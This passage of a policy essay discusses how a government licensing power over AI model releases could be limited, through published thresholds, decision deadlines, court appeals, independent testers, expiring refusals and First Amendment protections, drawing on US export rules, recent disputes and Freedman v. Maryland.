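For most models, these arguments favour less gatekeeping. A model that adds little to what people can already download should need no approval, and a required test is enough where the danger is uncertain but defenders can respond quickly. The case for a power to refuse release is strongest for a model that would give people a new and extreme ability, especially in biology, where defences are slow and the harm is irreversible. Even then, refusal must delay the danger long enough to be useful. If foreign developers will soon publish something equivalent, extending the rule to more domestic companies and more chips increases central power but does little for safety.

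A government that creates this power can limit it. The numbers in the table are examples.

| Limit | How it could work | Abuse it makes harder |
|---|---|---|
| Published thresholds | The law names the abilities, tests and scores that lead to refusal | Inventing a reason to block a particular company |
| Deadline | The body has 30 days to decide | Blocking a model by never deciding |
| Appeal | A court can quickly overturn a refusal | Punishing a company for its politics |
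| Independent testers | Two laboratories outside the body and the developer run the tests | Adjusting the results to suit the decision |
| Expiry | A refusal lapses after six months unless the body proves its case again | Keeping a model private after the reason has gone |
| Free-speech protections | The body may consider dangerous abilities but not opinions | Censorship |

The United States has recently lacked the first of these. In July, Kahn described American policy as a de facto licensing regime with opaque rules that officials seemed to improvise. The government has since written a framework for evaluating advanced models, but Techdirt reports that it does not plan to publish it. Companies that aren't allowed to read the framework can't show that officials have violated it. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model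 Licensing System*, still could not tell which models the framework covered or who was allowed to read it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the abandoned export rule on closed models' weights, had a better threshold. It exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. As open-weight models improved, the rule would have exempted more of the older closed models without an amendment.

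A release rule could exempt any model no more dangerous than one the public can already download. It should allow no margin above that level, since small increases add up, and it should compare tampered versions of both models.

Any deadline for the body needs a rule for what happens if the body misses it. If the developer may then publish, an understaffed office could accidentally allow a dangerous model to be released, and nobody could recall it. If the refusal stays in force, the deadline has no effect. A sensible compromise would be to make the government go to court when time runs out and explain why it needs longer.

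Courts can provide a real but unreliable check. After Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge, quoted in Mondaq's *The Orwell Card*, found that the measures "appear designed to punish Anthropic" and that national security concerns did not excuse courts from judging them. In September, however, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November. Appeals also help only developers whose models the body has refused. If the body wrongly approves a dangerous model, nobody has a reason to appeal until it is too late, so the independent testers should be free to publish a dissent before release.

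Refusals should expire because open-weight models catch up, and after six months a refusal may be blocking something the public can already get elsewhere. Making the body prove its case again would force it to check whether that had happened. The law that created the body could also expire, perhaps after five years, so that legislators would have to decide whether the danger still justified it.

The last limit comes from the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. In the 1990s the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, challenged export controls on encryption software and helped establish that computer code can be speech. The group argues that controls on AI models raise the same concerns and are especially open to abuse when officials impose them without clear and fair standards.

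Whether weights are speech is harder to settle, because people can read source code but can't read weights. One Lawfare article argues that weights are only instructions for a machine and don't deserve First Amendment protection. Another argues that language models have a good claim to be pure speech, so courts should apply their strictest test to any regulation of them. A third treats AI systems as tools for expression, with some protection but less than speech itself. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

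Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible, since the protections guard against censorship as well as against losing in court.

The main American precedent on licensing speech is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The court required the censor to prove that a film was unlawful, to approve it or go to court within a short fixed time, and to allow a prompt ruling by a judge. Later cases added that officials need clear standards for their decisions. Applied to models, these rules would stop an agency from blocking a release because the model criticises the government, or from delaying an application until the developer gives up.

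If the government must prove that a model is dangerous, some dangerous releases would be harder to stop, because the developer may publish whenever the tests are inconclusive. The Centre for Future Generations' tiered release avoids this by putting the burden of proof on the developer. A rule could combine the two approaches by changing the burden over time. An agency could hold back a model for 90 days on reasonable suspicion, using the time to run better tests and warn defenders. After that, it could keep blocking the release only if it proved the danger to a judge.
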